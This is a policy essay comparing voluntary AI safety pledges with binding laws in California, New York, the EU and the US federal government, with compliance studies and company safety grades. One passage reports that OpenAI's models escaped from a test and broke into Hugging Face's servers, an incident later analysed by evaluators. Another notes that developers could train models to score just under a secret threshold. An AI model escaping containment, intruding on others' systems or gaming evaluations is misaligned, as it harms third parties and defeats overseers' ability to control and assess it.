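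The European fine, by contrast, rises with a company's turnover. For a company with a turnover of $10 billion, a detection chance of about one in fifteen is enough to make compliance worthwhile, even without any loss of reputation. This advantage shrinks for smaller developers. A company with a turnover of €400 million would face a maximum fine of €15 million, so a one in ten chance of paying it gives an expected fine of only €1.5 million. The Commission may also fine a company far less than the maximum, because it has to consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted.

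Data Privacy and Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025) calls the American maximum fine of $1 million per violation "a high ceiling" that is likely to encourage compliance and documentation. It does seem likely to encourage documentation, because publishing a framework that a company has already written costs very little, so even a modest fine makes refusal pointless. But SB 53 sets the same maximum for a company that breaks its framework by releasing a model it had promised to hold back, and keeping that promise might cost tens of millions of dollars.

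A statute can also make violations more likely to be detected, by requiring companies to report incidents and by protecting whistleblowers. A company would find it harder to dismiss a finding by an attorney general than a newspaper story, so the finding probably does more damage to its reputation. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* lists lost goodwill among the risks of breaking SB 53. For a developer hoping for a valuation of $2 trillion, as Anthropic reportedly is, a fall of one thousandth of one per cent would cost investors $20 million. Publicity may well be the most powerful sanction in the American laws, but pledges already rely on it, and a delay that costs a small developer $20 million could cost a company of that size far more.

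Legislators have considered stronger penalties. California's SB 1047 would have allowed fines of up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a model that cost $1 billion to train, the first fine could have reached $100 million, and a one in five chance of paying it would have offset the $20 million saving. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024. Its successor, SB 53, at one stage set a maximum fine of $10 million, but amendments cut this to $1 million, according to a California Legislature analysis. New York's legislature also passed a version of the RAISE Act with a $10 million maximum for a first violation, then agreed to cut it to $1 million.

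A daily fine is another solution. Warner introduced a bill in July 2026 that would require developers to give the National Security Agency a model's weights at least 21 days before putting the model on the market. PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026) summarises the penalty as at least $100,000 for each day that a model remains available in breach of the rules. The minimum fine would reach $20 million after 200 days and $36.5 million after a year. A daily fine keeps growing while the company profits from the breach, so legislators don't have to estimate that profit in advance.

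### The bill that one senator blocked

On 29 September 2026, the day the executives signed the accord at the White House, Warner tried to pass a different bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). The bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set technical standards and security controls that developers must follow. Frontier developers would have to put safety plans in place and let the board examine each new model at least 45 days before release. They would also have to report safety and security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

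This timetable is slower than California's for ordinary incidents. The important changes are that a public body would write the standards and see a model before customers did. Under SB 53, the state learns about most problems from the company's own documents.

Warner asked for unanimous consent, a quick procedure that fails if any senator objects. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected. According to Roll Call, he said the bill would give too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and he preferred a role for "independent judges". He also wanted a federal law to deal with the "burgeoning patchwork" of state rules, and warned against legislating "hastily or in a closed manner".

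Senators never voted on the bill, so its failure doesn't show that most of them opposed mandatory reviews. In a newspaper article published the same day, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, called for compulsory testing before release. Cruz said he shared some of the worries about AI safety and was working with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, on his own bill about catastrophic risk. The senators disagree mainly about who should hold the power and what should happen to state law.

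About two weeks earlier in September, the Senate had blocked another AI bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, for which John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, had also sought unanimous consent (The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026)).

### Cost and slowness

Opponents object that binding rules raise costs and may help China. The three existing laws limit the burden by applying most duties to large companies or powerful models. Leading developers also already do much of what the laws require, such as publishing a safety framework.

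Warner's 45-day review would be a heavier burden, equal to between an eighth and a quarter of Amodei's estimate of the lead over China. But the delay would not accumulate from one model to the next. If developers kept working during the reviews, each release would come only 45 days later than it otherwise would have. A company might lose hardly any time if it gave the board access while it was still running its own tests. In PBS News' *Sen. Mark Warner says U.S. can strengthen AI safety* (2026), Warner argues that the United States can improve safety and still win the race. For a delay of this size, he is probably right. The delay would be much harder to defend if the board could extend its reviews indefinitely.

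The complaint that legislation is slow is fair in the case of Congress. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on the morning of Warner's attempt that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bipartisan bill before the November election. Senators had plenty of ideas, and in October Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published six principles for another approach (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026).

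States have been faster. California's SB 53 took about nine months to go from proposal to law. Regulators that already have legal powers can be faster still. The European Central Bank gave the largest eurozone banks until 31 October 2026 to show how they would defend against attacks that use AI. PYMNTS noted that bank regulators had begun acting on the problem months before the White House accord. They did not need a new law because legislators had long ago given them broad authority over banks.

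A law can also require regular reviews to keep it current. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether the legislature should update the law's definitions, with the first assessment due by 1 January 2027, according to the California Legislature's analysis.

Because legislation is slow, there is a case for starting early. In *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue* (Grube, 2026), Schatz says that Congress should make rules before something "horrifying" happens. If legislators wait for a disaster, they will probably write the law in a hurry and in anger, which Cruz says he wants to avoid.

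### Capture by large companies

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains so much influence over its rules that they serve the industry instead of the public. In AI, large developers might obtain strict rules that small rivals can't afford to follow, as the Federal Trade Commission's chairman feared, or weak rules that look strict.

The American laws show little sign of favoring established companies over start-ups. A start-up with less than $500 million in revenue is exempt from most of SB 53, so established companies bear most of the cost of compliance.

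There is more evidence of the second. According to the California Legislature, the amendments that cut SB 53's maximum fine also:

- narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm;
- excused false statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds;
- removed contractors from the whistleblower protections;
- took developers' assessments of internally used models out of public view.

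All of these changes made the law easier on developers, though some are sensible on their own. A company should not pay a fine for an honest mistake. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, told reporters that government should find out what "self-imposed regs they think they can operate within". That process would invite more changes of this kind.

Industry capture is a serious danger for legislation, but a poor reason to prefer pledges. A pledge binds only the companies that accept it, so the industry can veto the text from the beginning. With a bill, the industry's opponents can at least offer amendments, vote against a weak version and campaign on the result.

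### Conflicting state laws

Cruz objects to a patchwork of state laws because a developer may have to follow many at once. So far the differences are manageable. A company that discovers a critical safety incident has 15 days to report it in California and will have 72 hours in New York, so it can meet both deadlines by reporting within 72 hours. It would face a conflict only if one state required something that another prohibited, and the main duties in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act don't clash in that way. Separate forms, definitions and regulators still cost money, and that cost will grow if dozens of states pass their own laws.

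Congress could replace the state laws with a single national standard, and a June 2026 federal draft, the Great American AI Act, moved in that direction. According to ArcaMax, a document about the draft said it would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, while letting state attorneys general enforce the new standards. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* instead counted the Illinois law among those the draft would not override. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, shared the document's reading and called the loss of state laws a "generational mistake".

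By September, Senate negotiators were discussing a stronger bargain. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a draft that would override state AI laws but also impose a duty of care on developers (a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm) and let the federal government block unsafe models. Supporters of regulation could reasonably accept that trade, because SB 53 gives regulators no power to block a model and its fines are small.

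Congress could replace the state laws with something weaker, or weaken the federal powers later. ARI's coalition therefore wants a federal minimum that states may exceed. This would not give companies the single rulebook they want, but it would keep the state laws in force if the federal standard turned out to be poor. California's SB 53 follows the companies' approach within the state by preventing cities and counties from making their own rules for frontier models.

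## The case for combining pledges with law

Some supporters of binding rules also want companies to keep making voluntary commitments, because they think good laws often begin that way. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, an essay from the Paris AI summit of February 2025, Peter Wildeford called such commitments "a crucial stage in a well-established process".

### From company practice to law

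Wildeford uses aviation as an example. Airlines adopted safety practices and technical standards through their industry associations, and these later became the foundation for the Federal Aviation Administration's rules. Wildeford expects AI to follow a similar path. A company writes an internal policy, as Anthropic did in 2023. Governments then get several companies to make similar promises, as they did at the White House and in Seoul. The companies learn which measures work, and those become normal practice. If some companies ignore the practice or it proves too weak, legislators write it into law and can add to it.

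Combining pledges with law lets legislators see a rule working before they impose it on everyone. Wildeford cites the National Environmental Policy Act, an American law meant to protect the environment, as a cautionary example. Full reviews under the act sometimes take more than four or five years and have stalled clean energy projects.

The history of aviation supports this argument less than Wildeford suggests. In 1926, only twelve years after the first scheduled airline began flying, Congress passed the Air Commerce Act, which put the federal government in charge of licensing pilots and certifying aircraft. Aviation companies had lobbied for the law because they thought the business couldn't grow until flying was safer. Voluntary standards mattered, but they developed largely alongside the law.

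Safety frameworks are a better example of a voluntary commitment becoming law, having gone from the first company's policy to a legal duty under California's SB 53 in 28 months. That is quick compared with aviation, where the same path took decades, a pace Wildeford worried might be too slow for AI. But the companies had never agreed on how much risk was too much, so California's legislators had no common limit to copy.

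A practice can also gain legal force through the courts. If an AI system harms someone, that person can sue the developer for negligence, and the court decides whether the developer took reasonable care, partly by looking at what similar companies do. Once most developers test for a certain danger before release, one that skips the test becomes easier to sue, even if it never promised to run it. Courts can also decide that an industry's usual practice isn't careful enough. In 1932 an American court held the owners of two tugboats liable for not carrying radios, although many tugs then had none.

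OpenAI's global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, proposed that California, New York, Illinois and other states pass similar AI safety laws, and that Congress then adopt the resulting standard nationwide, as Gao (2026) reported in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Anthropic opposes a federal law that would displace the state laws unless it is at least as strong as those laws.

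Wildeford concedes that the gradual approach depends on surviving the early mistakes. After the Austin Dam collapsed in 1911, killing 78 people, Pennsylvania passed its first dam safety law. But a bad enough AI accident might leave nobody able to learn from it. Wildeford therefore thinks governments may have to impose strong rules earlier than they normally would, and accept that some will be badly designed.

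### Whether pledges delay legislation

A pledge might also remove the pressure to legislate. Voters who see executives making promises at the White House may conclude that someone is dealing with the problem. A commenter on Wildeford's essay warned that pledges could give people a false sense of safety, which would make the pledges counterproductive and not just ineffective.

The 2023 commitments give this worry some support. Adam Kovacevich, who led the technology industry group Chamber of Progress, said they put safeguards in place "while Congress works out a legal framework for AI regulation" (Chamber of Progress, *AI Companies Agree to White House Principles*, 2023). More than three years later, Congress hasn't passed one.

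Congress might have done nothing even without the pledges, as Nonnecke expected at the time. California passed SB 53 despite the pledges and built it on the companies' own policies. Ted Cruz blocked Mark Warner's bill on the day of the White House accord, but none of his reported objections concerned the accord. The worry that pledges discourage legislation is plausible for Congress but unproven.

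Giving pledges a fixed end date could reduce the risk. Companies would have to renew them publicly or explain why they wouldn't, and legislators would have a date to work towards in replacing them with law. Neither the 2023 commitments nor the 2026 accord gave legislators such a date.

### Broken promises as deceptive practices

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can already treat some broken promises as deceptive practices. Under a policy statement that the commission issued in 1983, it has to establish three things:

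1. The company made a claim, or left something out, in a way that was likely to mislead. The claim may be express or implied, and a blog post counts as well as an advertisement.
2. It was likely to mislead a consumer who was acting reasonably. The commission considers the overall impression the company gave, so small print may not save it.
3. The claim was material, meaning that it was likely to affect what people bought or how they used it.

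The commission doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

*Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"* (2023), a legal commentary published four days after the July 2023 announcement, argues that this law covers the White House pledges. Senior executives affirmed the pledges in public, and some companies repeated them on their websites, where customers could read them. The FTC had already brought many cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow Safe Harbor, a voluntary programme for moving Europeans' personal data to the United States. State attorneys general have almost identical powers.

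A first case of this kind usually ends in an order rather than a fine. The company agrees not to mislead people in the same way again, and pays a penalty if it breaks that agreement. Google accepted such an order in 2011 over Buzz, its social network. In 2012 it paid $22.5 million to settle charges that it had broken the order by misleading users of Apple's Safari browser about tracking. One of the charges concerned a voluntary advertising code that Google had said it followed. This voluntary promise had become enforceable, but only after an earlier case, and the penalty equalled about four hours of Google's revenue that year.

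#### Why vague promises are hard to enforce

Many of the Safe Harbor cases were simple because a company either held a current certification or didn't, and officials could compare its website with the register. The sixth White House commitment, to publish a report on each significant new model, is nearly as easy to check.

It is much harder to prove that a company broke its promise to "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams". A company that cut its safety staff by half could reply that the remaining staff have more authority than before. The FTC would have to show what a reasonable customer understood by the promise and that the company acted inconsistently with it. According to the commentary, the commission reads a statement as an ordinary consumer would, not as a contracts lawyer would. That helps when careful wording hides a clear message, but not much when the message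 itself is vague, because the customer comes away with no definite belief for the facts to contradict.

Materiality may be a further obstacle. People choosing a chatbot plausibly care whether it keeps their conversations private. It would be harder to show that they would have chosen a different one if they had known that its maker skipped an outside test for biological weapons risks. Executives have helped the commission somewhat on this point by saying publicly that safety is how a company earns customers' trust.

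The commentary predicted that the FTC "probably will" enforce the pledges, but the agency does not appear to have publicly charged a frontier developer with breaking one. It has acted over exaggerated claims about AI products, as in 2024 against DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer". Reporters also revealed in July 2023 that the FTC was investigating OpenAI, but neither that investigation nor the DoNotPay case concerned a promise to a government.

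Enforcement of this kind also discourages precise promises. If a company makes one, the FTC can try to prove that the company broke it, while a competitor that makes vague promises is fairly safe. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise the company to promise less or to promise it less clearly.

### The EU code of practice

The European Union handles that problem better, because a company there can't reduce its legal duties by promising less. The code of practice, finished in July 2025, has three chapters on how to meet the AI Act's duties: transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk.

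Signatories to the code accept more precise terms than those in the Act. The Act requires them to report serious incidents "without undue delay", while the code gives them two days to make a first report if an incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm to health.

In return, signing makes it easier to deal with the regulator. The European Commission focuses on whether a signatory is following the code, so the company knows in advance what officials will look for. The Commission also has to consider a company's commitments under the code when it sets a fine. It said that during the first year, until August 2026, it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. The Commission can still fine a signatory for breaking the Act.

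The large developers made different choices in 2025.

| Choice | Companies | How they show compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Signed all three chapters | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, among others | By following the code |
| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI | By following the code on safety, and by other means on transparency and copyright |
| Did not sign | Meta | By other means throughout |

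Meta's policy chief, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

A company that refuses to sign the code has to design its own measures and convince the Commission that they are adequate. The Commission's guidelines suggest comparing those measures with the code and explaining any gaps, so the company still ends up working through it. The company should also expect more requests for information and for access to its models, because officials will know less about how it complies.

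In principle, this is the soundest way to combine a pledge with a law. A company that refuses to sign still has to pay for safety work, so it can't free-ride on the companies that signed. The code can also be more detailed than a statute and easier to revise. But the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models only since August 2026, so it is too early to know how strictly it will treat a signatory that falls short or a non-signatory whose own measures are weak.

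### The executive order of June 2026

The United States took a different approach with Executive Order 14409, under which companies can volunteer their models for government review before release. President Trump had called off the signing of an earlier version on 21 May, saying he didn't want to get in the way of the American lead over China, as O'Brien (2026) reported in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*. That draft was already voluntary but would have given the government access up to 90 days before wider release, according to Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*. David Sacks got this period cut to 30 days and kept the framework voluntary while others pushed to make it mandatory, Axios reported in *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026).

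The text that Trump signed on 2 June, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to do two things. They had to develop a classified process for testing how well models can hack, and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can:

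- ask the government whether a model in development is covered;
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
- help the government choose those partners, which get early access so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

Under the order, the 30 days end when the developer plans to give the model to other trusted partners, which may be well before the public release that news reports often use to describe the period. The order also rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence or permit.

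The order makes the testing process classified, and Axios reported in *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) that the threshold is classified too. Officials share the results with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". There is a reasonable case for hiding the tests, because a developer that knew the exact tasks could train a model to score just below the threshold, and an attacker might learn which weaknesses most worried the government. But an outsider who doesn't know the threshold can't tell whether a company should have submitted a particular model.

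The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short to find the risks. Because the order's threshold depends on hacking ability, a model that was poor at hacking but very helpful to someone building a biological weapon might not qualify. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute welcomed the voluntary approach but told O'Brien that the NSA director's discretion could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it was clashing with.

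### The unpublished framework

The White House said it had finished the framework by the 1 August deadline, but it did not publish it. The order did not classify the framework or require officials to release it. An official told Axios that the lack of classification didn't mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

On 4 August, officials went through the framework with companies including Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI, according to *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (Axios, 2026) reported that officials didn't let anyone scan or photograph the document, so even the companies in the room have had to rely largely on memory.

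Public knowledge of the framework comes from people who attended the meetings or heard about them. According to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. One source summarised the definition as the government telling companies "you know what I mean". The framework excludes open models, which anyone can download. During a review, the model stays in a high-security environment, where employee access is restricted and logged in detail. Officials from several parts of the administration take part, with no single office in charge.

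#### The companies that edited the draft

The Office of the National Cyber Director reportedly sent a draft of the text to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which jointly submitted edits, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026), citing Politico, reported that the White House accepted their point about A/B testing, which means trying different versions of a product on different users. However, Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported on the morning of the meeting that the same companies had yet to see the details. The accounts are consistent if the companies had commented on an early draft but had not seen the finished version.

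Consulting the companies that will have to carry out a review is sensible, since they know how they test and launch models. The experts who drafted the EU code also consulted companies, but they published successive drafts, so a small developer or a safety group could see a change and object to it. Nobody outside the American process can tell what the three companies asked for or whether their edits weakened the framework.

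Stan (2026) noted in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House left most smaller developers and most open-source developers out of the preview. Some may decline to join because they know too little about the terms, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). Secrecy could therefore reduce participation in the voluntary programme.

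#### How voluntary the reviews are

The government has other ways to pressure companies that refuse. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. In a lawsuit, Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that the directive led to the worldwide suspension of both models within ninety minutes and relied on a power that officials had never used to control access to an AI model. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI privately agreed in late June to limit its newest models to government-vetted partners.

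Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Gao that companies cannot realistically refuse once the White House decides that a model threatens national security. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. That slightly overstates the evidence. Nobody has reported a company suffering for declining a review under the framework, although what happened on 12 June gives executives a strong reason to accept one.

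If so, the framework may influence companies more than an ordinary pledge does, but it lacks the protections of a law. A company fined under a statute can read the rule and challenge the decision in court, whereas one that loses the government's goodwill under an unpublished framework may not be able to show which term, if any, it broke.

### Whether anyone can check a secret pledge

Checking a promise requires knowing what the company promised and what it then did. Under the American framework, officials can do this because they have the text and deal directly with the companies, but the public can't. An outsider could know much more under the EU code.

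| | EU code of practice | Framework under EO 14409 |
|---|---|---|
| Text | Public | Withheld |
| Participants | Published list | No published list |
| Models covered | Systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Depends on a classified threshold |
| If a company declines | It must show compliance another way | The order sets no alternative duty |
| Penalty | Fines under the AI Act | None in the order |

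Even if a company announced that it had taken part, outsiders couldn't tell whether it had submitted the right model, handed it over on time or fixed what officials found. They also couldn't tell whether officials had treated its competitors the same way. Customers would therefore learn almost nothing from a company's claim that it complied with the framework, even if the claim were true.

Secrecy also blocks the ways a pledge might gain legal force. The FTC would struggle to show that a company had misled customers about terms they had never seen. Courts can't treat a practice as the industry standard if they don't know what it is, and legislators can't learn from voluntary terms they haven't read. On 9 September, 28 organisations from left and right told Trump in a letter that policymakers need full access to the White House's testing framework as they work to "codify guardrails on frontier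 AI" (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The White House had still not released it the following day, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, had sued for the text on 1 September under the Freedom of Information Act. It wants the framework, the terms of participation, the names of participants and the criteria for granting access, but not the classified tests or thresholds. In its complaint, it contrasts the government's silence with the response to an incident in July, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and the evaluators METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis of about 1,300 transcripts. Outside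 experts could study that failure but couldn't find out whether the government would test for it in its reviews.

Bank supervision offers a reasonable compromise. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret* argues that outside auditors of banks need to know how regulators define violations, and that the same should apply to AI. Bank examiners generally keep their findings about a particular bank confidential, but the rules they apply are public. The White House could follow a similar approach by publishing the framework, the list of participants and each review's start and end dates, while keeping the tests and results secret. Outsiders could then see which released models had been reviewed and how long the government had to examine them, but they would still have to trust officials about what the reviews found. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington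 is keeping its AI rulebook private* that Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman from Massachusetts, wants to give the work to a civilian agency that Congress can question about it.

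## Whether AI companies keep their commitments

The White House commitments of 2023 and the Seoul commitments of 2024 are public, so outsiders can compare them with what the companies did. Most of the largest developers have kept the commitments that are easy to see, such as publishing a safety framework. There is much less public evidence of how they protect their models from theft. Since 2025, several have also weakened their promises to stop if a model becomes too dangerous.

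### The White House commitments in 2024

Wang and colleagues made the most thorough check of whether companies kept the White House commitments. They scored each of the sixteen signatories on thirty yes-or-no questions, giving a point when a company's own documents showed it had done what the question described. They used evidence available up to 31 December 2024 and excluded leaks and press reports. The average score was 53.3%, and OpenAI scored highest, with 25 out of 30.

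| Company | Signed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | 83.3% |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | 80.0% |
| Google | July 2023 | 76.7% |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | 73.3% |
| Amazon, Meta | July 2023 | 66.7% each |
| IBM | September 2023 | 53.3% |
| Nvidia, Salesforce | September 2023 | 50.0% each |
| Palantir | September 2023 | 46.7% |
| Cohere | September 2023 | 43.3% |
| Scale AI | September 2023 | 40.0% |
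| Adobe, Stability AI | September 2023 | 36.7% each |
| Inflection | July 2023 | 36.7% |
| Apple | July 2024 | 13.3% |

The seven companies that signed first averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 44.6%. The first group's extra two months probably don't explain the gap, since both groups had more than fifteen months to publish something before the cut-off. Scores differed even more by membership of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body. Its six members took the top six places and averaged 74.4%, against 40.7% for the other ten companies. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the first signatories' businesses better.

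The companies did far better on some commitments than on others.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Watermarks and marks of origin | 92% |
| Public reports on models | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| AI for society's large problems | 35% |
| Rewards for outsiders who report faults | 34% |
| Protecting model weights | 23% or 17% |

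All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, which customers want to know anyway, but only five earned the point for reporting safety evaluations. Only OpenAI and Anthropic documented red-teaming on every danger the White House had listed, and only they had agreements to share non-public information with the government. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand the technology.

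There are two figures for model weights because Palantir's score in the paper's text doesn't match its score in the detailed table. The text lists Palantir among eleven companies with no points on this commitment, which gives an average of 17%. The table gives Palantir all three points, which raises the average to 22.9%. The text also gives Palantir and Scale AI lower totals than the table does, 36.7% each, but the averages of 53.3% and 44.6% fit the table. Model weights were the companies' worst result on either figure.

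An earlier check using a different method had similar results. A year after the first pledge, Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and six replied. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, she found progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research, but less on sharing information, public reporting and rewards for outsiders.

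### Limits of the scores

A company may score zero because it disclosed nothing, even if it did what it had promised. Only the sixth commitment, on model reports, required companies to publish anything. A company could protect its model weights well and have good security reasons for not discussing it. But Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI each disclosed some of their practices, so companies can evidently disclose something without revealing much.

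The study also scored each company's flagship model, although the July 2023 commitments covered only models more powerful than any then on the market. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a company broke its commitments.

The watermarking result is partly inflated because half of the signatories made no audio or image models and received full marks by default. The eight that did make such models still did well, averaging about 84%, and only Apple scored zero. Without the four watermarking questions, the average for the whole study falls from 53.3% to about 47%. The study made no similar allowance on protecting model weights for companies that develop few models of their own.

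The scoring was also generous in that a company could earn a point for one constructive step even if it contradicted that step elsewhere. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with two child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

Two of the researchers scored every question separately and agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, or 75.6%. They often disagreed because the commitments were vague, and the whole team discussed those answers on which they differed. Scorers who awarded points at random, at the study's average rate, would agree about half the time, so the method is much better than guesswork. OpenAI's one-question lead over Anthropic means little, but the gap of fourteen questions between OpenAI and Adobe is too large to be explained by differences in scoring.

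The study can't show whether the pledge changed anything. Companies had commercial reasons to describe their models' capabilities, and some may have planned to red-team them anyway. To estimate the pledge's effect, researchers would need similar scores from before July 2023 or from comparable companies that never signed. As a simpler remedy, Wang and colleagues suggest that future pledges require each company to report after six months on what it did for each commitment and what it changed.

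### Publishing a framework after Seoul

The Seoul signatories had until the Paris summit of February 2025 to publish their safety frameworks. Twelve of the twenty have done so, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. METR lists six that have not: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.

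The other two are harder to classify. IBM summarised its existing practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight failures among the twenty, including all three Chinese signatories. That stricter count seems right for IBM, at least, because the companies had promised a framework for severe risks and IBM's summary doesn't contain one.

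The *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, covers seven of the Seoul signatories. On 3 June 2026, almost sixteen months after the deadline, Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) still had no published framework. Mistral signed the EU code of practice and may have given regulators a framework under it, but at Seoul it had promised to tell the public.

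A company can also publish a framework that commits it to very little. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve published frameworks for SaferAI, a non-profit that studies risk management. They used 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and scored each company from 0 to 100% on each criterion. Anthropic came first with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%.

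Those scores are low partly because the standard is very high. Aviation and nuclear power have had decades to develop their methods, and Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark aspirational. But they calculated that a company that copied the best existing provision on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Most companies could therefore promise much more without inventing anything new. The researchers disclose one conflict of interest: SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%.

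The provisions on intolerable risk, which were central to the Seoul pledge, are among the weakest. All twelve companies scored below 25% for defining, in terms an outsider could verify, how much risk they would accept. They used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without defining them. The companies did publish the documents they had promised, but an outsider would struggle to tell when a company had crossed its own limit.

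The study scored only the text of each framework, so a company could score badly for a sparse document despite having careful staff, or well for a detailed document it ignored. Companies do not always follow their frameworks. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report evaluation results, although it had promised in its framework to share them.

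xAI's framework was then still a draft, with specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded the thresholds for hacking, Stelling and colleagues note, and the final version that xAI published in August no longer contained them. The timing looks bad for xAI, though it doesn't prove that Grok 4's results were the reason for the change.

### Company grades in 2026

The Future of Life Institute published its latest index in July 2026. Its staff gathered evidence on nine companies under 37 headings, using public documents and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six areas, including testing for dangerous capabilities and protecting whistleblowers, though not every expert graded every area. The institute averaged the grades on a scale from 0 for an F to 4.0 for an A.

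| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Seoul framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ (2.66) | Published |
| OpenAI | C+ | C (2.28) | Published |
| Google DeepMind | C | C (2.01) | Published |
| Meta | D | D+ (1.32) | Published |
| Z.ai | D | D− (0.88) | Signed, none published |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− (0.87) | Did not sign |
| xAI | D | F (0.65) | Published |
| DeepSeek | D | F (0.47) | Did not sign |
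| Mistral | Not graded | F (0.33) | Signed, none published |

Whether a company signed the Seoul commitments is a poor guide to its grade. Alibaba never signed them but was graded higher than xAI, which signed them and published a framework. The experts criticised xAI for having no procedure for deciding about release when a threshold is breached. Without one, the company can continue as before after breaching a threshold it has published.

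The index measures safety practice in general, and keeping promises is only part of that. One of its 37 headings covers support for a public call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, which no company had promised at Seoul or the White House. The experts also chose how much weight to give each heading, and the institute has added two headings and one expert since the previous edition. OpenAI's drop from C+ to C could easily reflect such changes. A larger difference, such as the one between OpenAI and Mistral, is more reliable.

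The Future of Life Institute listed Anthropic and Meta as having put most of their frameworks into practice, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still putting theirs into practice. Anthropic's entry relies on the company's own survey answer, and the institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies tell it.

The experts found that almost no company gets a genuinely independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing finished only after employees had been using the model widely. Tests that finish just before public release come too late to prevent any harm an unreleased model does while employees are using it.

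### Promises that companies rewrote

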